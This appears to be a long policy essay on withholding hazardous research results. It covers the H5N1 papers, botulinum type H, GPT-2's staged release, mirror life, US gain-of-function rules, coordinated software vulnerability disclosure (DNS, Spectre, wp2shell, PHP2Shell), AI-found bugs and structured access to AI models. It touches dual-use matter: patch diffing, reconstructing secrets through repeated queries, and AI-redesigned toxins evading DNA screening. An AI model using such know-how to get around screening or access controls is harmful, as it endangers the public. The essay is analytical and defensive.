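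On 20 December 2011, the NIH announced that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, had recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions of the H5N1 studies but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board feared that someone might build the virus and release it. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the recommendation was not binding, but both journals held the papers.

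Redaction could do little to hide the idea, since Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September. Health officials in countries with infected poultry wanted the details so they would know which mutations to look for, and vaccine researchers wanted them to test their products. In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, Zimmer (2011) reported that the virologist Vincent Racaniello favored full publication because the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh interest in a problem, and nobody can put them on a list of approved readers in advance.

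The American government promised to create a way for people with a legitimate need to obtain the missing details, but none existed when the board gave its advice. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, check them in dozens of countries, store the information and punish anyone who passed it on. The World Health Organization (WHO) was also worried about an agreement, reached only that year, under which countries share flu samples in return for a fair share of the benefits. Indonesia had supplied the original strain for Fouchier's work, but its scientists might have to ask permission to see the missing details. At a WHO meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, flu experts and officials concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay.

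Meanwhile, on 20 January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers had announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They extended it repeatedly before ending it on 23 January 2013. The pause did more than the redaction to prevent further hazardous results, and the researchers could start it themselves without waiting for a new system.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some revision. An NIH statement attributes the board's change of position partly to new information, including unpublished data on outbreaks, and to the direct value of the results for public health. The revised text also made clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after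 catching the virus through the air. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June.

The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and received the licence in late April. Of the journal, the American funder and the Dutch government, only the government had a clear legal power to stop him.

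Nobody is known to have misused either paper, but misuse would be rare in any case and might take many years, so this does not show that the board was wrong in December. A stronger criticism is that the delay had no clear purpose. Officials had no fix they could finish in six months that would make the details safe to publish, and they spent much of the time looking for a way to share what they had asked the journals to remove.

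### A toxin that turned out to be treatable

A case in California had a much clearer purpose, which was to keep a toxin's genetic sequence secret until an antitoxin existed. By 1970, scientists had discovered seven types of botulinum toxin, A to G, all of which cause paralysis. In 2013, researchers at the state's health department reported an eighth, which they called type H, from a baby with botulism. Available antitoxins did not seem to block it. After consulting several federal agencies, the researchers published the discovery but withheld the sequence. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual requirement that authors deposit sequences in a public database.

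An effective antitoxin already existed. According to CIDRAP, a team from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported in June 2015 that a licensed product combining antitoxins for all seven known types completely blocked the new toxin in mice and nerve cells. Type H was a hybrid of types A and F, and type A antitoxin neutralised it. The CDC's Susan Maslanka suspected that the California team had used an older military product that had lost some potency. The purified toxin also later proved less potent in mice than a common form of type A.

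Other researchers could have discovered sooner that type A antitoxin worked if they had had the sequence. Anyone who compared it with the sequences of known toxins would have noticed the similarity to type A and had reason to test that antitoxin thoroughly. Instead, federal scientists had to determine the sequence again from the bacterium, and published it in December 2014, about 14 months after the original report. By then they knew from the CDC's early results that treatment worked. The condition for ending the secrecy had probably been met from the first day, but the secrecy made that harder to discover.

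Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the NSABB, praised the California team for acting responsibly and the journal for publishing the warning without the sequence. But he argued that the team should have shared the sequence confidentially with qualified laboratories and sent them the bacterium sooner. He suggested that an independent third party could hold such data, or that the authors could agree to a date for making it public. Tiered access to withheld biological data follows the same idea. NPR (2014) asked the health department about the criticism, and the department later told CIDRAP that it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat.

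Some of the delay came from controls on the bacterium itself, which only approved laboratories could receive, rather than from withholding the sequence. Still, a team that withholds data until a defence is ready should at least share the data with the people who could build or test that defence.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published a paper on the method but released only a small version of the model, withholding the full version with 1.5 billion parameters. This reversed the H5N1 approach by giving outsiders the method but not the product.

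| Date in 2019 | Version released (parameters) |
|---|---|
| February | About 120 million |
| May | About 350 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave outside researchers early access to larger versions. A survey by Cornell researchers found that readers rated text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version, 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale. This suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger. OpenAI also built a program that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. When it released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

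By then, others had copied the model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built his own version and planned to release it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. They argued that withholding a model this cheap to copy gave no lasting protection and that defenders needed a copy to study. Leahy's restraint therefore delayed a public copy by about two months, roughly as one would expect from the unilateralist's curse.

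OpenAI used its nine months better than the H5N1 officials used their six, because it used what it learned at each stage to decide on the next. It is much less clear whether the staged release prevented any harm. Critics said from the start that the model was not very dangerous and that calling it dangerous was good publicity, and far more capable models have since become freely available without a staged release. The approach also requires a result that can be released in less powerful versions first. A developer can release a small language model before a large one, but half of a method for breaking a cipher may give a skilled attacker most of what she needs while being useless to defenders.

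### The warning about mirror life

The safest time to discuss a dangerous method is before anybody has it. Mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet, are an example. Most of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would have both reversed. It might grow largely unhindered, because immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules by shape and could fail to recognise it.

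In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. They judged that a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away but could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody should create one unless new evidence showed it to be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who co-wrote the warning, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

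The warning drew attention to a weapon that few people had considered. The mirror-life group accepted this because there was no recipe to steal and the remaining steps would take skilled laboratories years, and the warning could persuade many of those laboratories to stop. Szilard's warning in 1935 followed the same logic. It failed partly because he was alone and his colleagues thought the idea absurd, whereas the mirror-life group included people who had been trying to create mirror life.

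Conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore followed the warning about mirror organisms, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. In July 2026 the US government stopped funding work to create the organisms. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed this as what many of the signatories had wanted. Others think a ban is premature, and Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government had yet passed a law against the research. The warning has still achieved more than any redaction described here, although a field is unusually easy to halt when it has no working product and few people have built careers in it.

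### American rules on dangerous biology

The mirror-life funding ban is part of a broader American effort to stop hazardous biology research before there are results to publish. Dual-use research is work that could do both good and harm, and gain-of-function research is work that gives a pathogen new abilities. The government issued its first policy on reviewing federally funded dual-use research the day before the NSABB reversed its advice on H5N1, then added rules for universities in 2014 and guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017.

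In May 2024 the White House combined and extended these rules. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reports that the new policy covered more experiments than before, though fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. It was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order pausing federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and directing officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

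They missed the deadline by almost a year. In the meantime, the NIH suspended funding for 40 projects in July 2025. According to Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. Huxiu notes that about half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

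The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It drops the older lists of pathogens and bans federal funding for any experiment that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity or recreating an extinct one, if the experiment could also cause serious harm to society. That harm can include harm from an information hazard. Wain-Hobson points out that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

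If an experiment might meet the definition, the researcher and a committee at her institution must assess the risks and plan how to avoid prohibited work. A single national board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. A researcher whose project unexpectedly reaches a prohibited result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

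The policy contains much less about publication. A risk plan may include telling a journal about the research before submitting a paper, and authors must describe their precautions if the journal asks for them. Journals "should consider" stricter review of such papers, but this advice is not binding. The government has in effect moved its main control from journal review to the grant application stage, when it has far more power and the hazardous details do not yet exist.

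The policy's effectiveness depends on rules that agencies still had to write. The national board was due by 18 October and agency guidance by 17 November, although another passage of the policy gives agencies until January. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency's own requirements were ready. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

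Two gaps in the policy matter most for AI-run research. The funding ban does not cover a company that pays for its own experiments, although CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that institutions with federal life-science funding must report such privately funded work every year. The policy also permits purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the organism. An AI system could therefore produce a hazardous design, and its developers could publish it, without breaking the funding rules. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor such work.

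## Coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Unlike a dangerous biological virus, a software flaw can usually be removed, so coordinated vulnerability disclosure needs to keep it secret only until a fix exists or a deadline passes.

### From discovery to publication

The finder first checks that the flaw is real, usually by building a demonstration that triggers it on an ordinary installation. She then finds the maintainers, the people responsible for the program, and sends them a private report with the demonstration and her planned publication date. The maintainers confirm the flaw, work out which versions it affects, and write and test a fix. If other organisations redistribute the program, some of them receive the fix early under an embargo to prepare their own versions. On the agreed day, everyone releases the fix together and tells users, in a short notice, to update. The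 full technical account appears at the same time or some weeks later.

Much of coordinated disclosure depends on informal agreement. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), written for maintainers who often work in their spare time, advises them to answer a report quickly even if they have nothing to say yet, and to promise only dates they can keep. The private reporting form on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, has no field for a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the finder have to agree on one themselves.

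### Why finders set deadlines

A vendor pays to repair a flaw in its software, but its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack. If only the vendor and a patient researcher know about the flaw, the vendor can delay the repair indefinitely. A publication date makes delay embarrassing because customers can see who was responsible for it.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing a technical standard. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before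 giving details, so that users can install it. A vendor with a fix almost ready can get up to 14 days beyond the 90. Chainguard, a smaller security company, also allows 90 days in its *Terms and policies*, plus up to 14 more if the maintainer has scheduled a fix.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues tested whether vendors patch flaws sooner once they are public. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, to compare patching speed before and after disclosure. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of finishing a patch on each day of secrecy would take about 69 days to reach an even chance of having one. If disclosure raised the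 daily chance to 2.5%, it would take about 27 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than companies with closed code.

The study measured the effect of publication, and a deadline is only a threat to publish. Finders also choose which flaws to publish early, so some of the difference may come from the flaws rather than from publication. But a vendor that hurries after publication has good reason to hurry before it too, and recent figures are consistent with that. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 107 reports from that year. Vendors had closed 57 of them in a median of 42 days, and only three had taken more than 90 days. Another 44 were still open and within the deadline, so the final median will probably be higher. The other six were overdue. Five of those concerned Google's own Android software and Pixel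 phones, so a deadline doesn't guarantee a timely fix even at the company that set it.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been trialling a policy of naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding all technical detail. Announcing the trial, Willis (2025) explained that a chip maker may finish a fix long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on. He called this delay the "upstream patch gap" and hoped that early notice would lead phone makers to ask for the fix. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, Project Zero did not know when protection had first reached a user's device.

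Willis said that early notice would not help attackers, because a product's name is not a blueprint. That argument was reasonable in 2025 but is weaker now that attackers can point an AI model at any product on the list. In November 2026 the list contained 25 open reports about Apple's image codecs, the code that reads and writes image files. The benchmark by Simecek and colleagues suggests that such a hint is of some use, though its models were pointed to particular files, not just to a product.

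### Flaws with many owners

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw has an identifiable owner who can fix it, the fix reaches users quickly, and few people need to know in the meantime. An ordinary web browser bug meets all of these conditions, but a weakness in the mathematics of a cipher may meet none.

Early in 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could plant a false address and send a bank's customers to a fake website. The flaw was in the design, so many vendors' programs shared it, but a few vendors supplied most of the important programs. On 31 March, 16 engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a repair, and on 8 July the vendors released their patches together.

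They chose a fix that revealed little about the flaw. A forged answer had to match a random number in the original query, which had only 65,536 possible values. The patch added a second random value, which raised the number of combinations to as many as four billion. This made forged answers in general much harder to pass off, so someone who studied the patch could not easily tell which forgery method Kaminsky had found. The patch did not remove the underlying weakness.

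Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference on 6 August. On 21 July the researcher Thomas Dullien published a guess that was close to the truth. Matasano, a security company that already knew the details, then posted its own explanation by mistake. It removed the post quickly, but copies spread, and working attack code was public within two days. The flaw had stayed secret for the 99 days between the meeting and the patch, when secrecy mattered most. Network operators had 13 days to install the patch before the flaw became public, instead of the 29 that Kaminsky had planned.

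Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processors that let one program read data belonging to another. Google reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and told Intel about Meltdown soon afterwards. The companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, long after the 90 days that Google's Project Zero team usually allows before disclosure. Only a few companies designed the processors, but fixing the flaws also involved operating systems, cloud providers and computer makers. Nobody could replace the chips already in use, and the software workarounds slowed some machines down.

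Work on the repair revealed the secret. Linux developers work in public, and late in 2017 they were rushing through a large change to how the system handles memory without fully explaining why. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote that his company's chips did not need the change and mentioned the kind of attack it prevented. *The Register*, a technology news site, reported a serious processor flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned, after 216 days of secrecy.

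The long embargo also excluded many people who had to respond to the flaws. Some smaller cloud companies and operating system projects learned of them from the news. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the government's computer emergency team before the story broke, although some of its large customers had known for weeks or longer. Including these groups would have helped them prepare, but it would also have raised the risk of an earlier leak.

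### How a fix gives the flaw away

Suppose the old version of a program copies whatever a user sends it, and the patched version checks the length first. Someone who compares the two learns that the old version lacked this check and can try sending it something too long. This works even if the vendor publishes only the compiled program, because specialised tools can compare compiled versions too.

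Partial protections can reveal a flaw in the same way. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that when a large network starts blocking certain requests, outsiders can test which ones still get through and infer what the filter is designed to block. Fastly sells such filters and was criticising another provider for switching one on early, but the technical point is sound.

The patch gap therefore begins with attackers and defenders learning about the flaw at the same time. Defenders had very little time after 17 July 2026, when WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed two flaws that together let an outsider take over a site. A researcher at Searchlight Cyber, which named the flaws wp2shell, had found them with an OpenAI model in about ten hours for about $25.

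ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026) tracks the attacks that followed, using 700 decoys that the security company runs on the internet. The decoys received no requests of the relevant kind in the ten days up to 17 July. The first probe arrived at 08:12 UTC on 18 July, and mass exploitation began at midnight, about 16 hours later. ELLIO does not give the hour at which WordPress released the fix, so the first probe came somewhere between 8 and 32 hours after the patch, and the mass attacks between 24 and 48 hours after it.

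These figures all come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and gain from a sense of urgency. The timing is probably reliable, because decoys record when each request arrives, and an attacker may well have probed real sites earlier. The scale is less clear. ELLIO counted more than 11,500 sessions, but roughly 5,000 only looked for vulnerable sites, and two of the 241 source addresses tried to create an administrator account. Decoys also cannot show how many real websites attackers broke into. WordPress forced automatic updates wherever it could, which must have protected many sites.

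Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) says that public attack code appeared within hours of the patch. The company had held back its full technical account to give defenders a weekend to update, and released it once others had reproduced the attack. But two days before WordPress told the public, the company had told its own customers about the flaw and how to protect themselves. It presents this early warning as a reason to buy its service.

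The customers gained protection, and nobody has shown that any of them leaked the secret. But millions of other websites faced a greater risk of a leak without that protection. A hosting company that can protect thousands of sites has a better claim to early notice than a business that happens to subscribe. If finders can sell early warning, they also have a commercial reason to delay telling everyone else.

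### PHP2Shell

The PHP flaws of October 2026, known together as PHP2Shell, put much more strain on the procedure. PHP had an obvious owner and the flaws could be fixed, but many organisations had to prepare the update and tens of millions of servers had to install it.

@IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) describes the PHP project's own account of its delay in fixing a security problem it had partly known about for two years. In 2024 a developer working on the results of a security audit noticed signs of one of the flaws. Nobody had found a way to attack it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the project could not agree on one. The work stalled until 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack. The project then made the repair its top priority and finished in 71 days. It has called the earlier delay an organisational failure.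 In 2024 no outsider had set a date for publishing the flaw, though the working attack probably did more than any deadline to prompt the repair in 2026.

The table combines the PHP Foundation's timeline with Amazon's statement. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the timeline, and TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes the statement.

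| Time in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17th | Someone tries to use one of the flaws against an Amazon decoy |
| 20th, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identifiers spread on forums and social media, without technical details |
| 20th, 19:30 | The PHP project announces the coming fix and moves it from the 22nd to the 21st |
| 20th, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
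| 21st, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several new attempts at attack code |
| 21st, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21st, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fix |

Calif deleted its video, but copies spread and helped others work out the attack. Chainguard had received the patch in advance on the same terms as other distributors, and its release gave attackers something to compare with the old code more than six hours before most users could update. One later news report called the release an accident, but Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, has described it as deliberate. He told *Politico*, in an interview summarised in 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, that he had believed attackers were already trying to use the flaws. Others in the group disputed his evidence. Lorenc apologised but denied that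 he had harmed other defenders, and he called the amount of evidence needed to justify such a step a grey area.

Amazon's findings partly support him. Attack attempts had begun before he acted, though Amazon could not say whether they would have worked on real systems, so Chainguard's release probably did little extra harm. The precedent is more worrying, because if each distributor may end an embargo based on its own reading of the evidence, the most alarmed one sets the date for all of them, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* notes that the rules for sharing such information are not legally binding and work only because participants want them to. The PHP Foundation's main sanction is to stop trusting the offender with early patches, and its director said she hoped to rebuild that trust.

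Many organisations took services offline rather than wait for the PHP fix. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who could not patch to go offline. The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that took services down. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) also lists the St. Louis Federal Reserve's widely used economic database. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* notes that Australia's cyber agency shut the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

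Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, reported thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the evening after it. Most were probably not serious. Webglobe, a Czech hosting company with 1,200 servers, also recorded thousands of suspicious requests, but its technical director says in a sponsored Lupa.cz article, *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, that they came mainly from tools that check whether a server is vulnerable. The PHP security team tested the attack code that circulated immediately after the release and found none that worked.

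Working attacks came later. Researchers' decoys recorded the first confirmed break-in on 24 October, and the US cyber agency CISA added the flaws to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October. From 30 October, attackers used the flaws against Check Point security gateways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The most serious documented intrusion began at a Palo Alto Networks firewall. From there, the intruder entered a network affiliated with the US government and tried to steal its users' passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* warns that one form of the attack could copy passwords and keys from a server's memory without leaving a program behind. Installing the patch does not make stolen passwords and keys safe again, so owners of exposed servers also need to replace them.

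By mid-November the known break-ins were still few compared with the millions of attempts, and some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated. The attack turned out hard to carry out on real systems. The emergency shutdowns and fast patching may also have prevented some of the harm, but nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. More break-ins may come to light later.

Many services remained unpatched after the release. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports figures from Censys, a company that scans the internet, for about a week after the release. Among services that revealed their version, 11.2 million had a fixed one and 32.5 million did not. About 4.3 million services updated on each of 22 and 23 October, but the pace then fell sharply. Censys warns that the count overstates the problem, because some Linux distributions add a fix without changing the version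 number. But another 60 million services revealed no version, and a month after the release more than half of the services with known versions still appeared unpatched.

Many of those servers ran versions of PHP that had been unsupported for years. The PHP project published basic fixes for some of these versions, but somebody still had to install them. Webglobe updated the supported versions in about three hours and most older ones the same evening. It had to write its own fixes for the oldest versions, which took another day. A small business whose website a contractor built ten years ago may have nobody to do that work.

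### When a model finds thousands of bugs

Disclosure deadlines depend on reports arriving at a rate people can handle. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was making available only to selected organisations, had found thousands of serious flaws. Its technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, said that maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found so far. Anthropic had people check the most serious findings before reporting them, to avoid flooding maintainers with doubtful reports. Many flaws were therefore still in Anthropic's own queue, and their disclosure deadlines had not started. The share fixed was low partly because people were slow to check the model's findings.

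Anthropic promised to publish details of a flaw no later than 135 days after reporting it (90 days plus a further 45). In the meantime, it published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from the string, but changing a single letter of the document gives a completely different string. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can compute its hash, compare it with the published one, and confirm that the company had written exactly that text by the time it published the hash.

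For years, security researchers informally published hashes of reports they had not yet released. In *Policy and Disclosure*, an online discussion of Project Zero's early notices, one commenter called the new policy a big-company version of this practice. A hash reveals less than an early notice, since it need not name the product. It shows that a document existed, but outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw is real or serious until they can read the report. It also does not help a phone maker prepare for a fix.

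Software projects that receive vulnerability reports often have few maintainers. PHP has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Between July and late October 2026, the project published 15 flaws and also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In November it fixed 18 more flaws, including at least one that a security firm had found with AI.

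The PHP Foundation also uses AI to scan other people's PHP projects. In its *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), an engineer explains that he mainly prepares demonstrations, while each project's maintainers decide whether a finding is a security flaw, an ordinary bug or a mistake. They then disclose it on their own schedule. Nearly everyone he contacted had welcomed this. The arrangement lets the people who know the code best judge the findings, but it also leaves them with the work, and it would be harder to sustain if several companies sent findings to the same volunteer.

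OpenAI proposed a fuller procedure after the PHP episode. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes five stages. First, maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, using AI models to look for ways to bypass the fix. Second, they warn organisations that need time to prepare. Third, they warn governments, and fourth, a wider group of distributors and operators. Finally, they release the patch and help everyone install it. How early an organisation is told depends on how many others it protects, how long it needs, and whether it can keep the information secret. Each organisation receives only the details its job requires, and maintainers make the final decisions. Under these criteria, Searchlight's ordinary customers would have had no special claim to early notice. The criteria would not have prevented the PHP leak, which began with people who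 had heard about the flaws second-hand.

### The argument over 90 days

Critics of the 90-day norm think AI has made it obsolete. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) calls the usual window pointless now that AI agents search for flaws so quickly. The Linux kernel goes furthest, with a rule that treats bugs found this way as already public. At the rediscovery rate of 6 a year used earlier, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 would raise the chance that nobody else finds a flaw before disclosure from 23% to 61%.

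Criminals are also starting to use these tools. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* describes a criminal group that had prepared a mass attack on a system administration tool. Google's threat researchers thought AI had probably helped the group write its code. They alerted the vendor before the attack began, and waiting longer would have helped only the criminals.

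Defenders of a long window argue that good repairs take a long time. The PHP fix required major changes to the core of the language, and people worked on it through weekends. A 30-day deadline counted from Calif's report would have expired on 10 September, about six weeks before the fix was ready. Publishing then would have revealed to attackers a flaw that users could not yet fully remove. According to the project's advisory in its *News Archive* (2026), changing settings could reduce the risk, but "only an update is a complete solution". AI may speed up the writing and testing of fixes, but much of PHP's delay came from disagreement about which fix would break the fewest other programs.

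Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says the time between a public demonstration of a flaw and its appearance in attack tools has fallen from a month or two to hours or days, according to UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP*. This is a reason both to install patches faster and to wait until a patch exists before publishing a demonstration. Daniel adds that attackers have historically used only about 5–6% of known flaws, and he sees no sign that this share is growing.

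No single disclosure deadline suits both easy and hard repairs. In Project Zero's list for 2026, the volunteers behind FreeType, a program that draws text on screens, closed all four of their reports within four days. Imagination, which designs graphics processors, took between 84 and 101 days for each of its four. Imagination could not have met a two-week deadline, though FreeType would have had time to spare. A short default for simple flaws in a single program, with longer for flaws that many organisations must repair together, is more sensible. OpenAI's proposal leaves the length open but lists four reasons to reconsider it: attackers start using the flaw, news of it leaks, a public patch reveals it, or the repair stalls.

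Changing the deadline would do little to protect servers whose owners never install the patch. OpenAI has asked for views on whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to enter and repair systems that they own or are authorised to manage but have lost administrative access to. This could fix some forgotten machines, but it would not cover a stranger's abandoned website. A faulty repair could also shut down the system.

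## Giving vetted people access to a restricted result

Some people need a hazardous finding before it is safe to publish. A vaccine maker may need to know which mutations help a virus spread, and a bank may want to test whether its systems resist a new attack. Structured access lets them use a restricted result, or a model that can produce such results, without making it public. In 2011, no such channel was ready for sharing the withheld details of the H5N1 papers.

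The term "structured access" comes from AI. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls should stop the user from doing harm with the system, and from copying or altering it to escape those controls. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Approved customers sent text to the company's computers and got text back, but never received a copy of the model.

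### Using a result without holding a copy

Software is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information is a poor way to control the tool. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could not get any replies from it unless they found a substitute for the code online, and then they got the offensive replies too. Shevlane thinks the same is true of weapon blueprints and other "how to" knowledge, because readers know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for any purpose.

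Shevlane wrote about trained models, but some research results can also be offered as a service. A list of dangerous DNA sequences is hazardous to publish, but companies that make DNA to order need to check orders against one. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the Secure DNA Project, which the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019, encrypts both the customer's order and the list and compares them in encrypted form. The DNA company learns whether an order matches but can't read the list.

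How much a vetted person keeps when access ends depends on what she received.

| What she receives | Example | What she keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the finding | The full report on a software flaw | The whole finding, and any copies she made |
| A supervised look at it | The same report, read in a secure room | Whatever she remembers |
| Answers from a service | A check of a DNA order against a hidden list | The answers she has already had |
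| Proof that the finding is real | A demonstration of a broken cipher | The knowledge that it can be done |

Revoking access works well for a service because the user has to come back for every new answer. When the Commerce Department issued its order in June 2026, Anthropic could withdraw two models worldwide within hours. It could not have done this if customers had held copies. Someone who has read a research result still knows it after her access is revoked, though the threat of a lawsuit may stop her from repeating it.

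Some findings are hard to turn into a safe service. A laboratory that could break a cipher might offer to test keys for their owners, but unless it checked carefully who owned each key, it would be breaking into other people's messages for anyone who asked.

### From application to revocation

Operators of structured access schemes usually begin by sorting the material into tiers, so that a person who needs only a summary does not also receive the working code. Applicants then say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Checks may also cover the applicant's employer. For example, OpenAI asks organisations applying to one of its biology programmes which safeguards they have, such as anonymous channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insider threats.

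Terms of use limit what an approved person may do. In a special access programme for life-science research, OpenAI lets its models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse.

Limiting the number of questions a user can ask slows the reconstruction of hidden material from the answers. These limits protect a long list much better than a short idea. A series of n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so extracting a random 128-bit key takes at least 128 questions. A user restricted to 20 questions a month would need more than six months. But if the secret is which of 30 components contains a flaw, five well-chosen questions are enough, because 2⁵ is 32.

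Logs record who asked what, and they can help identify a user who is systematically probing for the restricted result. They also contain customers' confidential work, which is awkward for a drug company or a bank. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic at first required customers to let it store their data, then introduced a system for monitoring business use without storing it. OpenAI had recently previewed a similar system.

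### Redesigned toxins and the IBBIS tiers

The most complete example of structured access to a research result began with a weakness in DNA screening. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign ricin, a plant toxin. They chose versions that had different sequences but were meant to keep the toxin's structure and active parts. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. Screening software passed nearly all of the new versions.

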